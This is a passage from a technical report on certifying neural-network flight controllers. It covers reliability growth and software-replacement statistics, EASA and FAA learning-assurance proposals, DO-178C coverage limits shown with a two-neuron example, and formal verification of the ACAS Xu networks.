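The model also assumes that the flying stays equally hard. The X-62A team moved from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose passes, which could have produced more failures even while the controller improved. A team that flew its hardest test points first would see fewer failures later and could mistake easier flying for a better controller.

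Reliability can also stop improving. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, examines a set of 56 failures that Crow used to illustrate reliability growth. The number of failures divided by the testing time was 1.43 at the first failure, 0.15 at the seventh and 0.135 at the fiftieth. Nearly all the improvement came over the first few failures, and the rate was roughly constant for most of the test.

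### Rare faults and bad repairs

Growth slows partly because so many faults are rare. The earlier figure, that a third of faults each cause an error about once in 5,000 years, comes from Edward Adams's 1984 study of design errors IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. IBM presumably heard about such faults only because so many customers ran its software. If 5,000 machines run a program all year, a fault that rare will show up about once.

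Testing a single aircraft would almost certainly never reveal such a rare fault, but many rare faults together can matter. A program with 1,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 5,000 years, would fail about once every five years of running, or every 44,000 hours. If each failure destroyed the aircraft, the loss rate would be slightly worse than the two per 100,000 hours used earlier as a round figure for crewed fighters. Repairing one fault would reduce the loss rate by only 0.1%.

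Adams concluded that most of the benefit of repairs comes from fixing the few common faults that users find early, so a growth curve fitted to those repairs will tend to overestimate the benefit of later ones.

Repairs also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite Adams's data as evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. They add that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that few researchers had tried to model that harm. A team would have to run the repaired software for a long time to be confident that the repair had done no damage.

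Growth models suit a learned controller less well than they suit ordinary code, because they treat faults as separate items that engineers remove one at a time. Retraining adjusts the whole policy. It may fix the fault that prompted it but bring back one that earlier training had fixed, so the number of repairs doesn't reliably measure progress.

### Replacing a controller with one thought to be better

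A team that retrains its controller usually believes the new version is at least as good as the old one, but isn't certain. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues worked out how much credit that belief can justify in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020). Similar beliefs already play a role in regulation. French railway law, for example, requires a changed system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

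Their method needs two beliefs. One is how reliable the old system was, for instance 95% confidence that it failed less than once in 100 flights. The other is c, the probability that the new system is no worse than the old one. Many priors are consistent with these beliefs, and the method uses whichever gives the worst result.

Suppose the old system is known to fail on exactly 1 demand in 1,000, and c is 90%. Before any tests of the new system, its expected failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, because in the worst case a new system that isn't as good as the old one fails every time.

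A few successful tests make that worst case implausible. The table applies the paper's formula to an invented example in which an old controller flew 299 flights without a forced takeover. That record gives 95% confidence that its takeover rate is below 1 in 100. The middle columns show the worst-case expected takeover rate for its replacement. The last column is calculated from the uniform prior, without the old controller's record.

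| Clean flights by the new version | 90% sure it is no worse | 50% sure it is no worse | No credit for the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 21% | 33% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 6.7% | 14% |
| 21 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 4.3% |

Much of the earlier test evidence still counts in this case. With 90% confidence in the replacement, five clean flights support a lower expected rate than 21 flights would without the old record. Even 50% confidence helps after the first flight. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious value for bug fixes, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. These comparisons use expected rates, which are a less demanding measure than a 95% upper bound.

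In this example, no number of failure-free flights can bring the worst-case failure rate below 1%, because the assessor never claimed that the old controller was better than that. To justify a lower rate, the assessor needs some belief that the old system was far better than its bound, or even free of faults. In one of the paper's examples, the old system probably fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and the new one has handled 10,000 demands without a failure. The worst-case rate stays at 1 in 1,000, but it falls to about 1 in 27,000 if the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of being faultless. That belief might be reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown program, but it would be hard to defend for a large neural network.

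For very low failure rates, a little doubt about whether the new system is as safe as the old one can cancel the benefit of the earlier evidence. In another example, the assessor has a complete prior for the old system, with an average failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. If c, the confidence that the new system is no worse, is 90%, it takes 100,000 failure-free runs to support an expected failure rate of about 1 in 9,000 for the new system. The ordinary calculation, which ignores the old system and uses a 99% confidence level, requires only about 40,000. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, 100,000 runs support a rate of about 1 in 38,000, for which the ordinary calculation requires 175,000.

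Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's failure-rate distribution as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This may seem cautious, but it is optimistic. In the last example, it gives an expected failure rate of about 0.9 in 100,000 after 100,000 clean runs, while the worst case consistent with the same beliefs is 2.6 in 100,000. The difference arises because an improvement can turn a terrible system, which tests would quickly have exposed, into a mediocre one that can pass many of them.

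A longer record for the old system doesn't always help. Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car that moves to a new city, where the company wants to show fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles. In several of their cases, safe miles in the first city raise confidence up to about 500 million miles and then start to lower it. The car's record in the first city is by then so good that the claim that it will be no worse in the new city is very demanding, and the remaining doubt about that claim dominates the result.

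That example involves no software change, and Littlewood and colleagues expect their results to apply in the same way when a program moves to a new environment. They cite the guidance unit that the Ariane 5 rocket reused from Ariane 4. On its first flight in 1996, Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had, a number grew too large for the space the software had set aside for it, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. A controller with unchanged weights runs a similar risk when it moves from one aircraft to another.

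All these calculations depend heavily on the value of c, which a team has to justify. Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar past changes have made things worse. If 18 of a team's last 20 retrained versions had done no worse than their predecessors on hidden scenarios, the uniform prior would give (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 86%, for the next one. The accuracy of that figure would still depend on how well the scenarios represent real flight. The X-62A team probably has the records to make such an estimate but hasn't published one. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in any industry where an assessor had put a number on the belief that a new version is no worse than its predecessor.

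## How regulators approve flight software, and what they ask of learned software

Civil aviation regulators don't quantify that belief either. They judge new and changed software mainly by how its developers specified, built and checked it. Learned controllers fit this approach badly, and regulators in Europe and the US have spent several years working out what to add.

### From a hazard to an assurance level

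Approval starts with the aircraft and only later turns to code. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) show how the main standards fit together. ARP4754 covers the development of the whole system, ARP4761 covers the safety assessment, and DO-178 and DO-254 cover software and hardware, respectively. In the safety assessment, engineers list the ways each function could fail. The severity class of the worst failure determines the assurance level of the software that implements the function.

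The level therefore depends on what the network is used for. A network that suggests a cruising altitude to a pilot, who can ignore it, might be at level D. If the same network moved an airliner's elevator with no backup, it would be at level A, because one wrong command could destroy the aircraft.

DO-178C, the current version of the software standard, lists objectives for each level. An objective is something the developer has to show, for example that the code matches its design.

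| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement, every decision both ways, and each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and every decision both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No coverage requirement |

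Developers write high-level requirements, break them down into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. They trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Reviewers check each step. At level A, someone other than the author must do the checking for 30 of the 71 objectives.

Engineers write the tests from the requirements, and structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests ran. Suppose one line commands a pull-up if the aircraft is below its altitude floor and descending. Statement coverage requires one test in which the pull-up happens, and decision coverage adds one in which it doesn't. The level A criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, requires showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: low and descending, low and climbing, and high and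 descending.

Coverage is useful because it exposes code that nobody asked for. Suppose a programmer accidentally leaves in a line that commands a dive whenever the aircraft is less than 125 feet above the floor. Either a test goes below 125 feet and reveals the dive, or the coverage report shows that the line never ran and someone has to explain or remove it.

### A two-neuron network with full coverage

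A very small neural network can have the same fault without any such line. Let x be the aircraft's height above its floor in thousands of feet, and let u be the pitch command, positive for a climb and negative for a dive. The network is

u = max(0, 2 − x) − 5 · max(0, 0.5 − x)

Each "max" is one neuron, which outputs zero when the value inside it is negative. On a flight computer, the program would be a loop that runs the same few lines for each neuron and reads the weights from a table.

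One test at 1,000 feet is enough for full coverage. The first neuron outputs 1, the second outputs 0, and the network commands a sensible climb. The test runs every line and takes both branches of the program's one important decision, whether a neuron's value is above zero. Because that decision has only one condition, the test also meets the level A criterion. The same thing happens with large networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage of a neural network.

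At the floor, where x is 0, the command is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which is a dive. The network commands a dive anywhere below 125 feet, but the coverage report lists no unexecuted lines. The fault is in the weight of 5. With a weight of 3, the same code would command a climb at every height below 2,000 feet.

Tests that cover neurons instead of lines of code can still miss the dive. Two more tests, at 3,000 feet and 400 feet, would complete the network's possible combinations: both neurons off, one on, and both on. The network commands level flight at 3,000 feet and a climb of 1.1 at 400 feet, so it passes all three tests. The tests miss the dive because both neurons are on from 500 feet down to the floor, and the command changes from climb to dive within that range. Large networks can have so many combinations that no test programme could cover them all.

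DO-178C has rules for tables of data that a program reads. Engineers have to check each value against the requirements. They can do this for a table of runway lengths, but not for a neural network's weights, because no requirement specifies what each weight should be.

### Learning assurance, step by step

In Issue 02 of its AI concept paper, published in March 2024, EASA proposed filling this gap with learning assurance. This is a set of planned checks meant to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The checks must also show that the resulting component meets its requirements, copes with new inputs and tolerates disturbances. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA's version is a W, with a second V for the data, the training and the trained model.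 The conventional software around the network still goes through the ordinary standards.

Developers first describe the operating conditions for the whole system, which EASA calls the operational domain. They then write a more detailed description for the learned component, called its operational design domain, which gives the range and distribution of each parameter. Experts review the ranges and how the parameters depend on each other. Auditors can then trace the reviewed conditions back to the system's intended use. For the two-neuron network, a domain that runs from the floor to 10,000 feet would include the dangerous 125 feet, so later checks would have to cover them too.

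**The data.** Developers write requirements for the data's accuracy, labels, origin and completeness, then verify the data against them. They divide the data into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for comparing versions during training, and a test set for the final check. EASA expects strict independence between the sets for more critical software but might accept some overlap for less critical uses. The evidence from this step is the data sets and records of where the data came from and how the developers cleaned it.

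Completeness is the hardest of these properties to show. One method in Issue 02 divides the operating conditions into cells and counts the data points in each. Ten parameters with ten intervals each give 10 billion cells, so a million data points could fill at most one cell in 10,000. EASA acknowledges that assessing completeness usually takes several methods and a lot of expert judgement.

**Training.** The developer records the network's architecture, training method, settings and tools so that an auditor can trace a set of weights back to the run that produced it. If the developer wants to use the training process as evidence, the tools must be qualified separately, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers to rely on the frozen model that training produces.

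To verify a trained model, developers run the frozen model on the test set and compare the results with performance limits they set beforehand. They also test it with small input changes, unusual conditions and noise. These tests yield measured error rates, robustness results and an estimate of how much worse the model could perform on new data.

**Implementation.** Developers usually train a model on powerful computers, then convert it to run on a small certified one. The converted model may store each weight with fewer digits or do the arithmetic in a different order. As evidence, the developer records every conversion and shows that none of them made the model worse. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint study by the regulator EASA and Daedalean, a company that developed neural networks for aircraft, calls it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after conversion.

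Developers then have to show that the model in the aircraft behaves like the one they verified. Small differences can change the network's commands. If the two-neuron network's weight of 5 were 3.9, the network would command a slight climb of 0.05 at the floor. A flight computer that rounded weights to the nearest quarter would store 4, and the command at the floor would be zero. A comparison based on average error might well miss this difference. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the comparison has to take place in the integrated system, because tests of the separate hardware and software items can't establish the match. A later change of processor or compiler requires a new impact analysis, and the earlier approval doesn't automatically carry over.

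### How developers argue that a network generalises

Generalisation means performing well on inputs that weren't in the training data. EASA asks developers to put a number on it, and the simplest way uses the test set. Suppose a frozen network gets 1% of 10,000 independent test cases wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl use for their certificates, puts an upper limit on its true error rate:

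true error rate ≤ test error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of test cases and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With δ at 5%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most 2.2% on inputs drawn the same way as the test set.

This calculation assumes that the test set is independent of the choice of software. If the team tried K versions and kept the one that scored best on those same 10,000 cases, ln(K/δ) replaces ln(1/δ) in the formula. For 1,000 versions, the margin nearly doubles to 2.2 points.

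If the developer used the training data as evidence, K would have to be the number of networks that training could have produced. The last layer of each policy that Pope and colleagues trained had at least 49,152 weights. At 32 bits per weight, that layer alone has about 2 to the power of 1.6 million possible settings. A million training cases would give a margin of 74 percentage points, and a margin of one point would take about 5.5 billion cases. Researchers have tighter formulas than this, but a separate test set is still much easier to defend.

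The research needed to make these methods practical is unfinished. EASA (2024) published the results of MLEAP, a two-year project in which three organisations looked for ways to show that data are representative and that models generalise and are robust. They tested methods on aviation examples and proposed a practical version of the W-shaped process. According to the final report, developers still need efficient and practicable ways to comply with the concept papers in several areas.

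### Reinforcement learning and Europe's proposals

The three data sets suit a network that recognises runways, because people can collect and label thousands of runway pictures. A controller trained by reinforcement learning instead generates its own data by flying in a simulator, where each command affects which situations it meets next. Those situations have no labels giving the correct stick position.

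A developer could use scenarios in place of data points, with separate scenarios for training, for choosing a version and for the final test. The simulator's accuracy would take the place of data quality, and the reward would need a review like the one requirements get. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) develops an academic version of this approach. It adapts AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety arguments about machine learning, into a repeated process for reinforcement learning. The paper demonstrates the process on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting anything, a task very different from flying an aircraft in combat.

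EASA has published three main documents since 2024, and only the newest covers reinforcement learning. They also differ in how much human control they assume, which EASA groups into three levels. At Level 1, the AI assists a person, who makes and carries out the decisions. At Level 2, the AI can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the AI has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely (3A) or is not involved (3B).

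| Document | Learning methods | Levels | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) | Mainly supervised, with first objectives for unsupervised | 1 and 2 | Guidance, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Supervised and unsupervised | 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March, with EASA's responses pending in September |
| Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds 3 | Comments closed on 12 August |

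An AI agent on the X-62A would roughly fit EASA's Level 2, because the safety pilot can take over at any time. An uncrewed jet that a person monitors from the ground would be closer to Level 3A. EASA has no authority over either aircraft, but the comparison shows how much of the X-62A's evidence comes from the easier case of flying with a safety pilot.

Issue 02 also limits how critical the software can be. EASA said it would initially accept supervised networks only below levels A and B, and unsupervised ones only at level D. In conventional systems, designers can often lower a component's level by pairing it with an independent backup. Issue 02 rules out such reductions for items inside the learned component until people have more experience with the technology. A developer who wants a network in a critical function must therefore design the surrounding system so that the network's errors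 can't cause the worst outcomes.

Proposed Issue 03 is the first of EASA's papers whose categories could include something like a combat agent. In its announcement, EASA (2026) says that Level 3 opens the way to operations where the human user is remote or absent. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's opening chapters, reports that the evidence should cover the correctness, completeness and representativeness of the "training data, scenarios or knowledge base". For a reinforcement-learning controller, the scenarios matter most. Its developer would have to justify the choice of simulated fights, just as developers of image-recognition systems justify their choice of training images.

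The same chapters treat the operational design domain as a substitute for traceability. Engineers may be unable to trace a command to a requirement, but they can show that the command was given under conditions their evidence covered. EASA also accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system. For Level 3, it describes an independent oversight system that would take over the monitoring that a human does at lower levels.

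According to mefby, Issue 03 also introduces the idea of a "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, a special EASA board could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. This is sensible in principle, since people also die when regulators reject a system that would have prevented accidents. But the applicant would need good evidence about how often the system helps and how often it fails, and a new controller lacks that evidence. The paper's provision for "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data, could supply some of it.

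The binding rules will come from EASA's rulemaking task, not from the concept papers, and NPA 2025-07 is the task's first formal proposal. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would build this general framework into the rules for individual areas of aviation. That proposal had not appeared by 10 September, when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described it as a future step. NPA 2025-07 would not cover a combat agent that was trained by reinforcement learning and flies without a pilot aboard, because its training method and its level of authority would each exclude it.

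### The industry standard that is still a draft

Regulators usually accept an industry standard as a way to comply with their rules, as they do with DO-178C. The equivalent for machine learning is a joint document called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. A committee of companies, authorities and universities has worked on such standards since 2019. The two organisations behind the committee are SAE International and EUROCAE, whose presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the draft as it stood in August 2025.

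The standard's first issue covers only supervised networks that don't change after deployment and that the safety assessment puts at level C or below. Reinforcement learning is deferred to a second issue. The committee's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the organisations then aimed to publish in June 2026.

They missed that date. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. It also lists a separate report, due by 30 June 2027, that will analyse the gaps between reinforcement learning and ED-324. A gap analysis comes before a standard, so developers of learned flight controllers will probably wait well beyond 2027 for a standard they can follow.

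The presentation treats a deployed model as ordinary software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, which is debatable. This works as an administrative rule, since an authority has to approve or reject the model. But the presentation also describes safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds with some accepted error. A network that gets 1% of its inputs wrong can meet its requirement and still produce wrong answers many times a day, so the surrounding system has to handle these errors.

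### The FAA's case-by-case route

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describe Europe as starting with standards and the US regulator, the FAA, as starting with applications. The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles but no detailed certification rules. In it, the FAA tells developers to use existing safety processes wherever they still work, to begin with functions where errors do little harm, and to move to more critical ones as experience grows.

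The FAA and an applicant use an issue paper to record how they will settle a new certification question. Collins Aerospace used one for a function that recommends a cruising altitude. The function uses a compact neural network in place of a calculation that needs much more computing power. It is at level D because the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins described the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could show compliance, and the approved paper applies to several FAA equipment standards.

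The agreement sets a narrow precedent. Both sides chose the function because it was a low-risk way to learn what the evidence should look like, so they didn't have to decide how good the evidence would need to be if a wrong output could put the aircraft in a dive.

In meetings with industry since the roadmap, the FAA has also described properties it expects developers to measure in the finished model. They include how closely the outputs match the expected ones, the expected error on new inputs, the statistical confidence in the results, and how completely the data covers the valid inputs. Another is sensitivity, or how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.

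A sensitivity check would have caught the fault in the two-neuron network. At 400 feet the network commands a climb of 1.1, which looks fine. At 390 feet the command falls to 1.06, although an aircraft closer to its floor should climb harder. An engineer who saw this drop would have a reason to test lower heights, even without suspecting that the network commands a dive at 125 feet.

The FAA's main concern about ED-324 is that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model that goes into the aircraft. EASA is more concerned about timing and scope, because it wants the standard ready in time to support its own rules. If the two regulators ask for different evidence, manufacturers may have to certify the same network twice.

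### Military airworthiness and AI test guidance

US military aircraft don't need a civil certificate, but the armed services assess them in a similar way. Their engineers judge an aircraft against MIL-HDBK-516C, a 2014 handbook of airworthiness criteria, and each programme selects and adapts the criteria that apply. The handbook covers computer systems and software in general and has no separate set of criteria for neural networks.

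MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 system safety standard, sets how much checking software needs based on how bad the worst outcome would be and how much control the software has. The top control category is for software that can cause an accident before anyone could intervene. Software is one category lower if an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene. But when the worst outcome is catastrophic, both categories require the same full set of checks: analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing.

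The standard counts a loss of $10 million or more as catastrophic, so destroying an expensive jet qualifies even if nobody is aboard. An agent on the X-62A would probably belong in the second category, because automatic safety trips and a safety pilot can stop it, but it would still need the full set. The code analysis would then have the same problem as with the two-neuron network, because the behaviour is in the table of weights and the code is a harmless loop.

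The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in 2023, requires regression testing for any software change made after a weapon has completed its initial operational testing. The tests must confirm that the weapon's critical safety features still work. This is a sound rule, but it doesn't specify how much flight testing a retrained network needs.

More recent Pentagon guidance specifically on AI testing includes a December 2024 manual on operational testing and a February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing. Both treat testing as continuing throughout a system's life, which suits software that engineers change almost daily. Neither gives a number of flights or a failure rate that would be enough to approve a learned flight controller. Valpiani's remark that the military had no pathway for certifying such agents in flight-critical systems referred to this missing decision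 rule.

### Whether a good process means fewer failures

Critics object that nobody has measured how much this work reduces failures. DO-178C warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate. The permitted rate for a catastrophic failure condition is 100 times lower than for a hazardous one, but moving from level B (hazardous) to level A (catastrophic) adds only two objectives, stricter coverage and more independent checking. Those additions may well be worthwhile, but nobody has shown that they make software 100 times less likely to fail.

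Defenders of the process point to its record, especially the finding cited by Levy and Perl that investigators had attributed no commercial crash to a failure in DO-178 software. This record supports their case up to a point. If such software had flown a billion hours without causing a crash, the 95% upper bound on its average crash rate would be three per billion hours, far lower than any bound from laboratory testing.

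The record's meaning depends, though, on what counts as a software failure. In both 737 MAX crashes, the MCAS code met its requirements. The error was in those requirements and in the safety assessment behind them, where Boeing had classed unintended activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. DO-178C is good at making code match its requirements. The danger with a learned controller is mostly in behaviour that the requirements never described, so the record is weaker support for learned controllers.

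The safety record of certified software also reflects backups, trained pilots and manufacturers who correct faults that airlines report, and nobody can say how much of it is due to the development process. Learning assurance has no comparable history. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected Europe's first formal approvals of AI systems only by the end of 2025.

The advantage of learning assurance over the conventional process is that it produces a measured error rate for the finished model. Experience in service can then show whether that measurement was accurate, at least at the levels where regulators are willing to start. Regulators allow a major failure condition, the kind behind level C, to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 1,000 airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year would complete in about five weeks. For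 a level B function, the same fleet would need ten years.

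## Proving properties of a neural network controller

A test could reveal the two-neuron network's dive only if it used a height within 125 feet of the floor. A mathematical proof can cover every height in a stated range. It needs no confidence level and no assumption about how often each height occurs in service. Such proofs are possible because a frozen network is a fixed formula.

### Bounding a network's output

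Take the version of that network with the safer weight of 3:

u = max(0, 2 − x) − 3 · max(0, 0.5 − x)

As before, x is the height above the floor in thousands of feet and u is the pitch command. The aircraft must climb at every height from the floor to 1,000 feet above it, which means for every x from 0 to 1.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works out the range of each neuron separately. The first neuron's output lies between 1 and 2, and the second's between 0 and 0.5. The lower bound on the command is then 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, which doesn't rule out a dive. This bound is too low because it combines the first neuron's output at 1,000 feet with the second's output at the floor, and the aircraft can't be at both heights at once.

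A better form of bound propagation keeps track of x by using straight lines. The second neuron's output falls from 0.5 at the floor to zero at 500 feet and stays there, so it never rises above the line 0.5(1 − x). Putting that line into the formula gives

u ≥ (2 − x) − 1.5(1 − x) = 0.5 + 0.5x

The command is therefore at least 0.5 at every height in the range, which completes the proof.

With the original weight of 5, the same step gives u ≥ −0.5 + 1.5x, which is negative near the floor. The negative bound could mean a real fault or a loose bound. To find out, a verification tool can split the problem by whether the second neuron is on. Above 500 feet it is off, and the network commands a climb of 2 − x. Below 500 feet it is on, and the command is −0.5 + 4x, which is negative below 125 feet. The tool can then report a specific height, such as x = 0, at which the network commands a dive.

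Splitting every neuron this way would determine whether a property holds for any network of this type, but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, so a practical tool has to avoid checking nearly all of them individually.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers computed the best advisory for a large grid of encounters and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified flight computers. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

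Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The software picks one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

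Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten requirements on these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Their tool extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities, to neurons that switch on and off. It searches for an input that breaks a requirement, letting some neurons temporarily hold impossible values and repairing them one at a time. It splits a neuron into separate on and off cases only after five repairs. After the tool had split about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

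| Requirement | Networks | Result | Time for completed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distant, much slower intruder keeps the "clear of conflict" score below a set limit (a low score is good) | 45 | Held for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| No "clear of conflict" for an intruder directly ahead (two versions) | 42 each | Held for all | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| Strong right turn for a near intruder approaching from the left | 1 | Held | 5 hours |
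| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | None |
| After a weak left turn, with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Broken | 11 hours |

A proof's usefulness depends on the requirement being proved, and one requirement was questionable. It stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder, and 35 networks violated it. Engineers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory.

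Verification tools have become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest that still includes 186 ACAS Xu checks. These checks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but the contest now allows 116 seconds for each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors.

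Larger networks remain difficult to verify. In 60,000 checks on image classifiers, 2,994 did not finish within the 1,000-second limit. Those checks covered only small changes to individual pictures. A flight controller's requirement may cover a wide range of speeds and altitudes, which leaves more neurons that could be either active or inactive. The policies that Pope and colleagues trained for simulated dogfights also had 41 times as many neurons as an ACAS Xu network.

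Verification tools can also be wrong. The contest deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and gives 10 for a correct one, and some of its problems contain deliberately hidden violations. Rounding is a particular concern because many tools use methods designed for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Katz and colleagues limited the rounding error in their tool but acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee it never affected a result.

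### Unsafe encounters with the network in the loop

Each requirement in the table is an open-loop property, meaning that it concerns a single output from a network. Collision avoidance is a closed-loop property, because it depends on how the aircraft responds and what the network commands next.

Even in the two-neuron example, the jet can go through its floor when the network's command is correct. With a weight of 3, the network commands a climb at every height below 2,000 feet. But suppose a jet is 200 feet above its floor and descending at 150 feet per second. If the climb command produces an upward acceleration of 1 g, the jet needs about 350 feet to stop descending, so it goes through the floor.

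Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove closed-loop safety for the prototype networks. To make the problem as easy as they reasonably could, they assumed that the sensors were perfect, the intruder flew straight at constant speed, and the aircraft carrying ACAS Xu followed every advisory exactly and at once. A real system has to handle much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

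The researchers first rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks could receive only a finite number of inputs. They then started from every possible collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step, they ran the networks to see which earlier states would have produced the turn that led there. If a chain reached back to a starting distance of more than 60,760 feet, the encounter could end in a collision. If every chain ended before reaching that distance, the rounded system was safe.

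The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying the encounter on the original networks, without rounding, confirmed it. In one case, a fast intruder came up behind an aircraft that was already moving out of the way, and the system turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to +180°, two numbers for the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

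Many of these cases would have been hard to find by random simulation. In batches of 1.5 million encounters, an average of 17 per batch ended in a collision when both aircraft flew at the same altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. In 150 million such simulations, every collision occurred with the ACAS Xu aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or slower, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

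The proof succeeded when Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and it covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. It applies to the system with rounded inputs, so an aircraft would have to round them in flight too. The method also checks for collisions only once a second. Two jets closing head-on at 2,400 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot danger circle in about 0.4 seconds, so a collision could fall between two checks. The method can be extended to continuous time, but the analysis becomes more cautious.

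These results concern an early prototype and are little evidence about the later ACAS Xu standard. They do show that passing open-loop checks is weak evidence of safety in the air. All 42 networks checked met the requirement to turn when an intruder is directly ahead, but meeting it doesn't establish that the turn comes early enough or that the next advisory won't undo it.

### Storing the network's mistakes

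The ACAS X tables also allow a different kind of guarantee, because they contain an approved answer for every situation on their grid. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) train each network on the full table, run it on every grid point and store the correct advisory in a small table wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the software checks the small table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there.

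They built these "safety nets" for two simplified, open-source systems modelled on ACAS X, one that commands turns and one that commands climbs and descents.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections, approximately | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
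| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |

The full ACAS X tables would need at least 4,096 MiB of memory, but a current flight management computer has about 512 megabytes. The combined system pairs a neural network with a table of the network's mistakes. It matches the reference table at every grid point however poor the network is, since a worse network only makes the table of mistakes larger. Christensen and colleagues trained and tested the network on the same data. This is normally a serious error, but here the grid contains every case the guarantee covers, so the network doesn't have to generalise. They argue that this satisfies EASA's objective of quantifying generalisation, because the remaining error on the grid is zero.

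A real encounter almost never falls exactly on a grid point, so the software rounds to the nearest one. The grid for turns has 41 bearings, about one every 9 degrees, and the guarantee doesn't show that the nearest point's advisory is right for encounters between points. Other researchers had earlier built a safety net and proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to loss of vertical separation.

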